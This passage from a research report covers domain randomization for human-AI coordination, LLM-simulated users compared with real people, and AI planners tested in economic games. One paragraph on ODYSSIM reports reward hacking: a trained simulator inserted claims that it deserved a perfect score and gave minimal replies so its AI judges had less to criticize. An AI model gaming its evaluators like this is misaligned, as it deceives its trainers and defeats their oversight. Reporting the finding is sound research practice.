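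Forty people played with GOAT in a test. In the kitchen with two kinds of soup, it scored 38 percent higher than the previous best method in the comparison. In an easier kitchen the difference was not significant, possibly because both methods were already close to the best achievable score. The comparison did not include Liang and colleagues' strongest agent, which used human games to steer the generator, so it does not show that a better search removes the need for human data.

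OpenAI found that random disturbances prepared its robot hand better than disturbances designed to make it fail. GOAT suggests that a deliberate search can help if it is limited to situations where success is possible. For a city, searching for the worst case might return only scenarios in which every charge fails, while searching for regret would target scenarios in which the proposed charge fails but another would have worked.

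### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Fictitious Co-Play trains agents for one kitchen at a time. When Jha and colleagues tested them in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, the agents scored zero in every one.

Jha and colleagues then did the reverse, training an agent only with copies of itself but in a stream of randomly generated kitchens. They cite robot domain randomization as a precedent. In tests with 80 people, their agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens that were new to it but that Fictitious Co-Play had trained in. A rival method that had also trained in those kitchens scored higher still, but participants rated the agent trained in many kitchens more highly, and it bumped into them least.

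Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, offer an explanation for why varying kitchens would help agents cooperate with people. They trained ten agents separately in each of five standard kitchens and then paired them up. In one kitchen, agents scored an average of 163 with their own copies but 59 with the other agents. The researchers then repeated the training with games that started from situations taken from matches between different agents, such as unusual positions or objects in unexpected places. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, but the average score with other agents rose to 140.

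They conclude that most failures in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. If that also holds for human partners, adapting to a partner in this game is more like adapting to an unfamiliar floor than it first appears. A cook who leaves dishes on the wrong counter mainly changes the state of the kitchen, and an agent can learn to cope with that without understanding the cook.

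Gessler and colleagues also built harder kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and must communicate it to the other, and their remedy was not enough there. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 194 with copies of themselves and -30 with unfamiliar agents, because they communicated through private codes such as placing a particular ingredient on a counter. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 23 with unfamiliar agents, and Other-Play averaged -11. These tests involved only agents, but they show how much harder coordination becomes when it depends on shared meanings.

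Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in, the agent scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and Jha and colleagues' method. Participants also rated it the most adaptable.

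The agent's memory contained information about its partner's skill, much as the robot hand's memory contained information about the size of the cube. Zhang and colleagues could estimate from it how much training a simulated partner had received, and the estimates improved as a game went on. With people, the estimates loosely matched how experienced the players said they were. When its partner was skilled, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the last one, but with a less skilled partner it walked to another pot that needed only one more onion, to make sure of at least one soup.

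### Limits of the cooking experiments

Unlike a city and its drivers, the players in these games share a goal and know what it is. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

The rules are fixed too. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Players cannot leave the kitchen, bring in someone else or have the recipe changed. They may combine the six actions in ways the agent does not expect, but they cannot add new ones. In this report's terms, the experiments test parametric uncertainty about people while removing most structural uncertainty. This is an achievement, since human habits are harder to describe than friction, but it does not address structural uncertainty such as the court that the planners forgot.

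The games are also very short. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a human study with four-minute games, a length chosen partly to give agents more time to adapt, and notes that many earlier studies used games of a minute or less. People respond to the agent within a round, for example by doing more of the work when it is unhelpful. But they have no time to build a reputation, organize or change their goals, so the experiments provide little evidence of how people would respond to a plan over the longer term.

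Most of the experiments involve one person and one agent. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require an unrealistically large pool of partners. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that training agents to cover the range of possible partners becomes inadequate as teams grow, because each additional person brings new ways to divide the work. They rewarded agents for creating opportunities for teammates and for moving the team towards patterns of play that had worked well in training.

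They tested this with 30 people, ten of whom each played alone with the agent and 20 of whom played with it in pairs. They report significant gains over both rival methods in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With two people in one of the kitchens, for example, their agent's team scored 479, compared with 435 and 423 for the rivals. The sample is too small to show how performance changes as teams grow, and even the three-player teams are far smaller than an electorate.

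### Diplomacy and human conventions

Experiments with the board game Diplomacy give a better idea of what happens when interests conflict. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They write orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Winning without allies is hard, but promises are not binding.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained agents without human data to play a form of Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages. Their agent was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game, their agent trained from scratch did poorly among agents built from records of human play.

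The difference makes sense. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe whatever the opponent's habits. With seven players, success depends on who supports whom, and self-play can settle on conventions that human-like players do not share.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiated in writing and relied heavily on human data. Meta's researchers trained its language model on messages from human games. Cicero planned its moves by predicting the other players' actions with a model that stayed close to recorded human behavior. In 40 games in an online league, it averaged more than twice the score of the human players.

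The Diplomacy agents trained from scratch practised with copies of themselves rather than with a deliberately varied pool, so their results don't show that randomizing partners would fail in such games. But a pool would probably have to be enormous to include human conventions by chance. A small kitchen has only a few sensible ways to divide the work, and 32 separate training runs may find most of them. There are far more ways to signal an alliance or punish a betrayal, and people use only some of them. A city that negotiates with a transport agency and neighbouring towns is in a similar position, so its planners would need records of how such bodies have behaved to decide which simulated partners to include.

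## Tests of simulated people against real people

The partners in the cooking games varied only within the few moves the games allow. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may offer much more variety because they have learned from so much human writing. A modeller can give a language model a persona, a short description such as "a retired bus driver who distrusts the council", and have it act as that person. Drawing a new persona for each run is a form of domain randomization that doesn't require the modeller to choose a number for trust or patience.

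Domain randomization helps with social uncertainty only if simulated people vary in the ways real people do. Several studies have tested this by giving both groups the same tasks or questions.

### Randomizing an agent's surroundings

*AgentRobustBench* already applies domain randomization to software agents. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose using it more widely for agents built from language models. Besides making tools fail, they suggest varying users' typing errors, wording and language, adding misleading duplicates of tools, and attaching hidden fees to some tools.

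The user's language alone can greatly change a model's error rate. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 percent of tool calls when users wrote in English and 28.5 percent when they wrote in Chinese. For another model, the rate rose from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. The models often interpreted the request correctly but filled in values in Chinese where the tool required English.

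Of these variations, only the typing errors, wording and language concern people, and they change how a request looks rather than what the person wants or does next. A company may decide to charge a hidden fee, but the simulated company does not raise the fee when customers find a way around it. To randomize reactions, designers need simulated people who can respond.

### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

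Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language models with 451 recruited people in the role of the customer in τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. The agent helps customers of an airline or a shop, can look up and change their records, and must follow company rules. A program then checks whether the records are correct. Normally a language model plays the customer. In this study, people played the same customers from the same instructions, covering 165 tasks three times each. The agent was the same throughout.

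They summarized the comparison in an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four describe behavior: how customers communicate, how they give information, how they seek or provide clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these is an average over several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite expression. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

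$$100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

which is 100 when the two are equal and falls as they move apart. For example, 49.0 percent of messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's, for a score of 48. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, for a score of 7.

The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that language models and people gave the agent afterwards. The table shows the results for people and three of the models. The figures for people come from comparing separate groups of participants with each other, so they show how much similarity to expect from a perfect simulator.

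| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 32.6 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 46.6 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 44.9 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 |

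DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 models, and the lowest score was 46.9. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored well below Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that reached 69.5.

The simulated customers were generally too polite, too uniform and too forthcoming. In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, the real person gave little more than a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed every detail, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent had opened the wrong booking. The real person kept saying it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different route.

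Such customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent. It did worse with four models that their developers had specially trained to imitate people or play characters than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, rather than to more realistic behavior.

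The program's scores also often disagreed with the participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it had marked as successes. In the notation of domain randomization, the score J was wrong as well as the customer parameters ξ, and simulating more varied customers would not correct the score.

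The participants were Americans playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake might behave differently. The index also mostly compares averages, so a high score would not establish that a simulator covers the range of real customers' behavior. A simulator in which every customer is polite in 15 percent of messages could get the same politeness score as one in which a few customers are always polite and the rest never are.

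### Errors that every persona shares

One possible remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a real customer. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human figure of 6 percent, and expressions of emotion became rarer instead of more common. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one set of instructions, so better ones might work.

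Drawing many different personas cannot remove an error they all share, just as simulating more cities cannot restore a court that all of them lack. Suppose the city's planners ask simulated drivers the highest charge they would pay, and the true average is 5 dollars. Each simulated answer contains two errors. One differs from persona to persona, averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of 4 dollars. The other is the same for all of them: the model is too agreeable, which adds b = 2 dollars to every answer. If the planners average the answers of n independently drawn personas, their typical error (the root mean square) is

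$$\sqrt{b^{2}+\frac{\sigma^{2}}{n}}.$$

| Number of personas | Typical error in dollars |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 |
| 16 | 2.24 |
| 400 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 |

The first few personas reduce the error a lot, but after that it stays at 2 dollars however many more the planners add. A large sample also makes the wrong answer look precise. With 400 personas, the planners would report about 7 dollars, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 40 cents.

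Switching to another model may not help either, since most of the general-purpose models overstated the customer-service agent's performance. More detailed personas can also add to a shared error. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group that builds simulated copies of survey participants, found that adding detail to the personas shifted the results in a politically progressive direction.

Simulated people sometimes leave out a whole type of behavior. In *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations*, Wang, Lucas and colleagues (2025) simulated 80 people with different personas during a school shooting. Experts expected 12 percent of people to freeze and 10 percent to fight, but the simulated people almost always hid or ran. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the personas, for example by making a security guard a former combat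 medic, until the mix of behaviors came close to the experts' estimates. This reduced the mismatch by 84 percent on average. The method could restore freezing and fighting only because the experts had listed them, and it matched the crowd to expert opinion, not to records of real shootings.

The city could treat a suspected shared error as a parameter. In each run, the simulator would draw one correction between 0 and 4 dollars and subtract it from every driver's answer. A memory-based policy could then use early payments to work out how agreeable the population is. This applies domain randomization to the whole population instead of to each person separately. But the planners would need some evidence from real people to know that the model was too agreeable and roughly by how much, just as OpenAI needed recordings of the real robot hand to centre its ranges.

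### Averages, individuals and spread

Studies that test simulated people against real surveys and experiments have produced very different results, partly because they measure different kinds of accuracy. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. These are average effects, such as how far a message shifts a group's opinion, and predicting them well does not require knowing how any particular person will respond.

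Also in 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, reported less encouraging results from a larger set of tests of digital twins, which are language models supplied with detailed information about a specific person. DAPLab's data set for building them contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The comparison covered 164 outcomes, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, which corresponds to about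 4 percent of the variation between people. They were only slightly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal information.

The difference from Park and colleagues' result may be partly due to the measure. If 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80 percent of the time, but its answers do not distinguish one person from another and so do not improve the correlation.

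Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were more rational than people. The lack of variety may matter most for domain randomization. A planner who sets a charge for thousands of drivers needs the right mix of simulated drivers, but doesn't need to predict what each real driver will do.

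Suppose 50 of a city's 100 drivers would pay a charge of up to 2 dollars and the other 50 would pay up to 8. A simulator in which every driver would pay up to 5 dollars has the right average. In the simulator, a charge of 5 dollars raises the most money, 500 dollars. In reality, only half the drivers would pay it, so it would raise 250, whereas a charge of 8 dollars would raise 400. This error does not appear in the average, unlike the shared error of 2 dollars.

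Individual accuracy matters more when a plan depends on a few people, such as a judge, a minister and the head of a transport agency, because their differences don't cancel out as they would in a large group. A simulator might model judges in general realistically and still be little help in predicting what the judge hearing the case will do.

### Training simulators on human behavior

Chatbots may be too agreeable when they play customers because developers train them to be helpful. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training models to imitate people. They combined 62 public data sets into 21.4 million interactions, including chatbot conversations, online discussions and psychology experiments. Many records did not describe the speaker, so a language model wrote a description from the first 60 percent of the conversation. The researchers trained a model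 to continue the human side, then trained separate specialist models on 23 tasks, and finally trained a single model on the specialists' best responses.

For tasks without a simple right answer, the researchers used a method from *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI judge criticizes a response in words and the model tries again. The judges were easy to exploit. In simulated social encounters, the model began inserting remarks such as claims that the relationship deserved a perfect score, and did so in about 20 to 25 percent of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty. Where judges subtracted points for mistakes, the model gave short replies like "I'm fine", which left little to criticize. A model trained to simulate people can therefore learn to exploit errors in its training, just as a robot's policy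 can exploit errors in a physics simulator.

The finished model did well at playing a τ-bench customer, although its training data included no customer-service conversations of that kind. It scored 93.2 for reactions, compared with 93.5 for people. However, the reaction score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach in all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow an agent's mistake. Its overall score was slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's. The OdysSim team also warns that imitating average behavior well does not mean imitating any specific population, and that its data over-represent English-language and Western sources.

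In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) focused on difficult user behavior. They started from 2,155 chatbot conversations in which users had also reported their private reasons and reactions. With a language model's help, they identified 13 patterns, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then rewarded their simulator for showing these patterns naturally and at suitable moments.

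Only about 0.5 percent of the examples fell outside the 16 categories that Phan and colleagues had given the language model at the start. That may mean the list is nearly complete for conversations with chatbots, or that the model fitted what it found into the categories it already had.

On a version of the index without customer ratings, Phan and colleagues report 80.2 for their simulator, 80.4 for OdysSim's and 76.7 for GPT-5.5, compared with 91.8 for people. They also used simulated users to train agents on several kinds of task. With nine unfamiliar simulated users, agents trained with their simulator averaged 29.5 and agents trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. The agents trained with their simulator did better with all nine. But all nine were language models, so the test cannot reveal a weakness caused by an error they share.

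### Training with simulated users and testing with real ones

The most direct test of a simulator is how well an agent trained with it works with people. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) applied this test to an earlier generation of dialogue systems. Hired participants talked to systems trained with different simulators and rated them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to language models in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

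One experiment compared four kinds of simulated user by training a copy of the same small assistant with each and keeping everything else the same. The simplest was a language model told to play a user. The second began each conversation with a real person's opening message. The third drew a random persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user who expects short answers, which makes it the closest to domain randomization. The fourth was a language model trained further on messages real users had written to chatbots.

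Suh and colleagues then compared the assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with AI judges checking each response against a list of requirements. They also had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and choose the better response each time. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, with ties counted as half a win.

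| Simulated users in training | Wins on the benchmark | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model, random personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with real people, training an assistant with the plain role-playing model made no detectable difference, but training it with the model based on real messages clearly improved it. In a direct comparison, people preferred the second assistant 57.3 percent of the time.

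Random personas helped on the benchmark. The assistant trained with them beat the one trained with plain role-play in 56.6 percent of comparisons, but lost to the one trained with realistic users in 58.5 percent. Suh and colleagues did not include the random-persona assistant in the test with people, so its value outside simulation is still unknown.

Using larger language models for the random personas did not significantly improve results. Larger models trained on real messages did help, and the largest raised the win rate over the original assistant to 75.0 percent. A more capable model seems to make a better simulator when it has human data to learn from, which is consistent with the finding that the most capable models often weren't the most realistic at simulating customers.

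As with OpenAI's robot hand, the difference could be missed in simulation. When the plain role-playing model played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with realistic users scored 88.7. When the realistic simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. In a related comparison that used the version with real opening messages, the gap between the assistants grew as conversations with the realistic user went on. Checking a policy with a different simulator can therefore expose some weaknesses before anyone tests it on people, provided the second simulator does not share the first one's errors.

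These results concern people who want the assistant to succeed and who have left millions of messages to learn from. A city introducing its first road charge can't count on its residents wanting the charge to succeed, and it has no records of how they respond to one. Its planners could train simulated residents on records from other cities, but they would have to assume that their own residents will react in much the same way.

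## Rules for groups designed in simulated societies

A game partner or a customer-service agent deals with one or two people at a time, but a road charge applies to a whole population of drivers, who respond to each other as well as to the charge. Several research groups have trained AI planners to set rules like this for simulated societies, and a few have then tested the rules on real people in games played for money.

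### Taxes in an artificial economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the software company Salesforce, describes a simulation in which an AI planner designs income taxes. Four workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers are more skilled and earn more per house. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

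The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. Each worker tries to end up with a high income after tax for little labour, while the planner pursues a social goal, such as equality multiplied by productivity. The planner's problem is

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(\pi,\rho^{*}(\pi))\,\big]$$

where π is the tax rule, ρ*(π) is the behavior that serves each worker best under that rule, and J is the score on the social goal. The workers' behavior depends on the tax, so the simulation includes a response to the plan.

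Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. A later paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), explains the remedy. The workers first practise under highly random taxes, and the planner starts learning only once the workers can cope with a wide range of taxes. This is domain randomization applied to the workers, with the tax system as the uncertain quantity. Zheng and colleagues say their method escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each tax. That is true inside the simulation, but real people may adapt differently.

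They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a simple economy where 100 workers each made a single decision about how much to work, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is optimal in that economy. In the economy with houses and trade, the planner scored higher than the formula on equality multiplied by productivity, by 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten.

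Trade explains much of the difference. The formula assumes that one worker's reaction to a tax does not affect the others. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder's income led that builder to buy fewer materials. This reduced the earnings of the workers who gathered them, even though those workers earned too little for the tax to apply to them.

The simulated workers also learned a form of tax avoidance that nobody had programmed. Where the top rates were low, skilled workers alternated between high and low incomes. For example, a tax might take 40 percent of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 percent of the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years then pays 80 coins in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. A modeller who had only varied a rate of tax evasion would probably have missed this strategy.

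In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of the learned tax schedules with people. They recruited Americans online in two batches of 58 and 57, and put them in groups of four to play five-minute games. Each player earned about 11 dollars for half an hour. In one batch, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no tax. In the other, it did significantly better than the formula, no tax and a version of the US federal schedule on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

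The game people played was simpler than the simulation. Players could not trade because the researchers found no trading interface that was usable enough, so the test left out the main reason for the planner's advantage over the formula. The tax schedule was also fixed, whereas the planner in the simulation could change it every year. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, an adjustment that required data from real players.

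Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and some found ways to trap another player in a corner. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute this to the lack of trade, which gave players less reason to want their neighbours to prosper. The learned schedule did reasonably well despite the blocking, which is mildly encouraging. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen social goal and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out.

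### Redistribution by majority vote

The AI Economist's workers are rational by design. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained simulated players to imitate people in an investment game. The game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, players receive coins and choose how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before a referee divides it among them. If the referee always divides it equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4, although the group gains 0.6. Contributions therefore tend to fall over time.

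Training an AI referee directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to play and vote like them. They then trained the referee to win these virtual players' votes, tested it with real people, added the new data and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played under two referees and then voted on which should run an extra set of paid rounds. One player always received 10 coins per round, and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. The table compares the AI referee with five rivals.

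| Rival referee | Share of votes for the AI referee |
|---|---|
| Divides the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Pays in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Pays in proportion to the share of their own coins that players contribute | 54.5% |
| AI referee trained with rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| People trained as referees | 63.3% |

The simulation correctly predicted which of the first three rivals would be strongest in the vote. Koster and colleagues ran a tournament among many possible rules with virtual voters, and the third rule in the table won. It was also the hardest of the three to beat with real voters. Under the most unequal endowments, people had no clear preference between it and the AI referee.

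The fourth row bears most directly on social uncertainty, because the two AI referees differed only in their training partners. The referee trained with rational players learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and everybody, including the poorer players, ended up with less. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two referees were about equally popular. The rational model of people was therefore good enough when players started equal but badly wrong when one started richer, and the researchers needed real players to find this out.

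### Sharing a common resource

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a resource that can run out, whereas every round of the investment game began with the same number of coins. A planner hands out money from a common pool to four players, who each decide how much to return. Returned money grows before it goes back into the pool. If players keep too much, the pool empties and the game ends.

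The simplest rules give player i the amount

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where R is the size of the pool and c is what a player returned in the previous round. If w is 1, everybody gets the same. If w is 0, players receive money in proportion to what they returned, so anyone who returns nothing gets nothing from then on.

To build their virtual players, the researchers first had people play several hundred games with w drawn at random. This gave them data on how people respond to a range of rules. The city has no such data before its first road charge. The researchers trained the virtual players to imitate these people, and then trained a planner with memory to maximize the virtual players' earnings.

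Another 640 people then played in groups of four for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Under equal shares, only 5 percent of the groups still had money in the pool at the end. A half-and-half mixture (w = 0.5) raised this to 30 percent. Proportional shares kept 60 percent of the pools going, but never with all four players still active, because some had returned nothing and could not rejoin. The trained planner kept 65 percent going, and in more than half of those games all four players were still active. Players under the planner also took home much more money, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule.

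The planner had learned to be generous when the pool was full and to cut off players who returned little, but only for a few rounds. No value of w produces this rule, so the virtual players had to predict how people would respond to a rule outside the range they had learned from. Their predictions closely matched the results. This is the strongest evidence from the group experiments that simulated people can predict reactions to an untried rule, although players still made the same single choice of how much to return.

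The long-term prediction remains untested. Simulated games under the planner lasted 271 rounds on average, nearly seven times as long as the games people played.

Koster and colleagues also studied the planner's decisions and wrote a simpler rule that imitated them. In later tests with people, the rule performed about as well as the planner and was more popular. The planner's objective had included only money, so its training did not reward rules that people understood or liked.

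### What the players could not do

The stakes in all these games were a few dollars or pounds, and most participants finished within half an hour. A driver who faces a charge every working day has far more reason to look for ways to avoid it.

The players also had very little power over the rules. In the investment game they could vote for one of two referees, but not propose a third. In the common-pool game they could not talk to each other, punish anyone or vote to exclude a player. Koster and colleagues deliberately left out these options, which include some of the responses that matter most in real communities, to test what the allocation rule could achieve alone. They cite earlier experiments in which people contributed more when they could talk, and cooperated more when they could vote to exclude those who gave nothing.

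None of the games had political parties, courts or a press. The rich player who disliked the rational referee could only stop contributing, while a rich resident who dislikes a city's charge can also hire a lawyer, fund the opposition or give interviews. A planner trained on the games' data could not learn about such moves, because no participant could make them.

Koster and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their findings do not support government by AI, and Zheng and colleagues do not endorse their tax schedule for use in a real economy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, also warns against using its results for actual policymaking.

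### Richer simulations without a human test

Later projects have studied larger groups and more realistic problems. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) replaces the single pool with a network in which every member is also a local pool for others. However, as the problems become more realistic, rules become harder to test on the people they are meant for.

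*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner on COVID-19 records from 186 countries. Each week the planner set lockdown and travel restrictions, each at one of three levels. It outscored the governments' actual decisions by 12.5 to 9.5 on a combined measure of infections, deaths and recoveries, but only in a simulated comparison. A second stage trained and tested a planner in a standard epidemic model, again without real governments or populations.

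The planner never chose the strictest lockdown, although its score did not count the economic cost of one. This is possibly because governments imposed strict lockdowns when outbreaks were at their worst, so these measures appear alongside bad results in the records. If so, the planner wrongly learned that strict lockdowns cause bad results, and varying the severity of the outbreak in training would not correct the error. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that real governments had more options than the planner and faced economic, social and political constraints that the model leaves out.

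Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to social media in *PolicySim*, which they present as a way to evaluate changes to a platform before trying them on users. They trained a small language model on real posts from Twitter (now X) and used it to simulate users with different profiles, who post, reply and follow each other. A learning algorithm then chose which posts to recommend to whom, or how widely to show each user's posts, and adjusted its choices based on how the simulated users reacted.

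One experiment aimed to get people who disagreed about abortion legislation to interact without abuse. The share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4 to 56 percent, and a measure of toxic language fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a second experiment, the algorithm reduced the spread of a false claim from 40 to 24 percent, compared with 26 percent for a simple trial-and-error method.

Huang and colleagues compared the simulated users with real ones only on ordinary behavior. The model matched a real user's action, such as posting or reposting, 66 percent of the time after training and 61 percent before. For opinion trends, they checked that the simulated average moved as they expected after news events. They report the interventions' effects only on simulated users.

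Posts written under a platform's existing recommendations are weak evidence of how people would behave under different ones. PolicySim therefore has weaker evidence of how people respond to a changed rule than the common-pool experiment, whose designers varied the rule with real players before training anything.

PolicySim's results also show a side effect that its objective did not include. In the abortion experiment, the average opinion of the simulated users moved towards support for anti-abortion laws, from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from -1 to 1. If real users reacted the same way, a change meant to improve debate would also have shifted opinion on the issue. Only a test on people could show whether this is a real risk or a quirk of the language model.

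### Societies with hidden rules

In all these projects, the designers decided which actors and causes the simulation would contain. In DARPA's Ground Truth programme, researchers had to work out the actors and causes themselves. The organizers knew every causal rule, so they could measure how much of the structure the researchers had missed.

*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the four societies from one research team's point of view. In the first, city residents worked, ate out, made friends and sometimes fell ill. In the second, groups competed for income and held elections. The third faced a hurricane, and the fourth was a state with an insurgency and food shortages. The researchers did not know who had built the societies, and they sent every question or request for data through a separate evaluation team.

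The researchers explained a society by drawing a map of its variables and the causal links between them. Some of their predictions were about hypothetical changes. The builders scored the recommended actions, or prescriptions, by running the society with those actions and checking the result against a goal, such as more friendships or less disease.

The table shows the third-round scores from *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had the most data in that round. The first figure in each cell is for a team led by the University of Chicago and the second is for one led by Johns Hopkins University.

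| Society | Variables found | Causal links found | Proposed links that were real | Acceptable predictions | Acceptable prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City life | 45%, 42% | 17%, 15% | 19%, 26% | 32%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| Groups and elections | 47%, 58% | 15%, 15% | 34%, 28% | 50%, 75% | 33%, 83% |
| Hurricane | 30%, 30% | 7%, 16% | 13%, 18% | 44%, 31% | 83%, 66% |
| Insurgency | 13%, 33% | 11%, 13% | 2%, 9% | not scored | not scored |

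Even under these favourable conditions, the teams found at most 17 percent of the causal links, and most of the links they proposed did not exist. If a planner had turned one of these maps into a simulator and randomized the strength of every link, most of the real links would still have been missing, however wide the ranges.

Yet many of the prescriptions worked. In the city, all of both teams' prescriptions met the standard, although fewer than a third of their predictions did. A prescription can work without a full understanding of the society, since one or two strong causes may be enough to move an outcome in the right direction. Graziul and colleagues similarly argue that the answers to practical problems are often simpler than the novel causes researchers like to publish.

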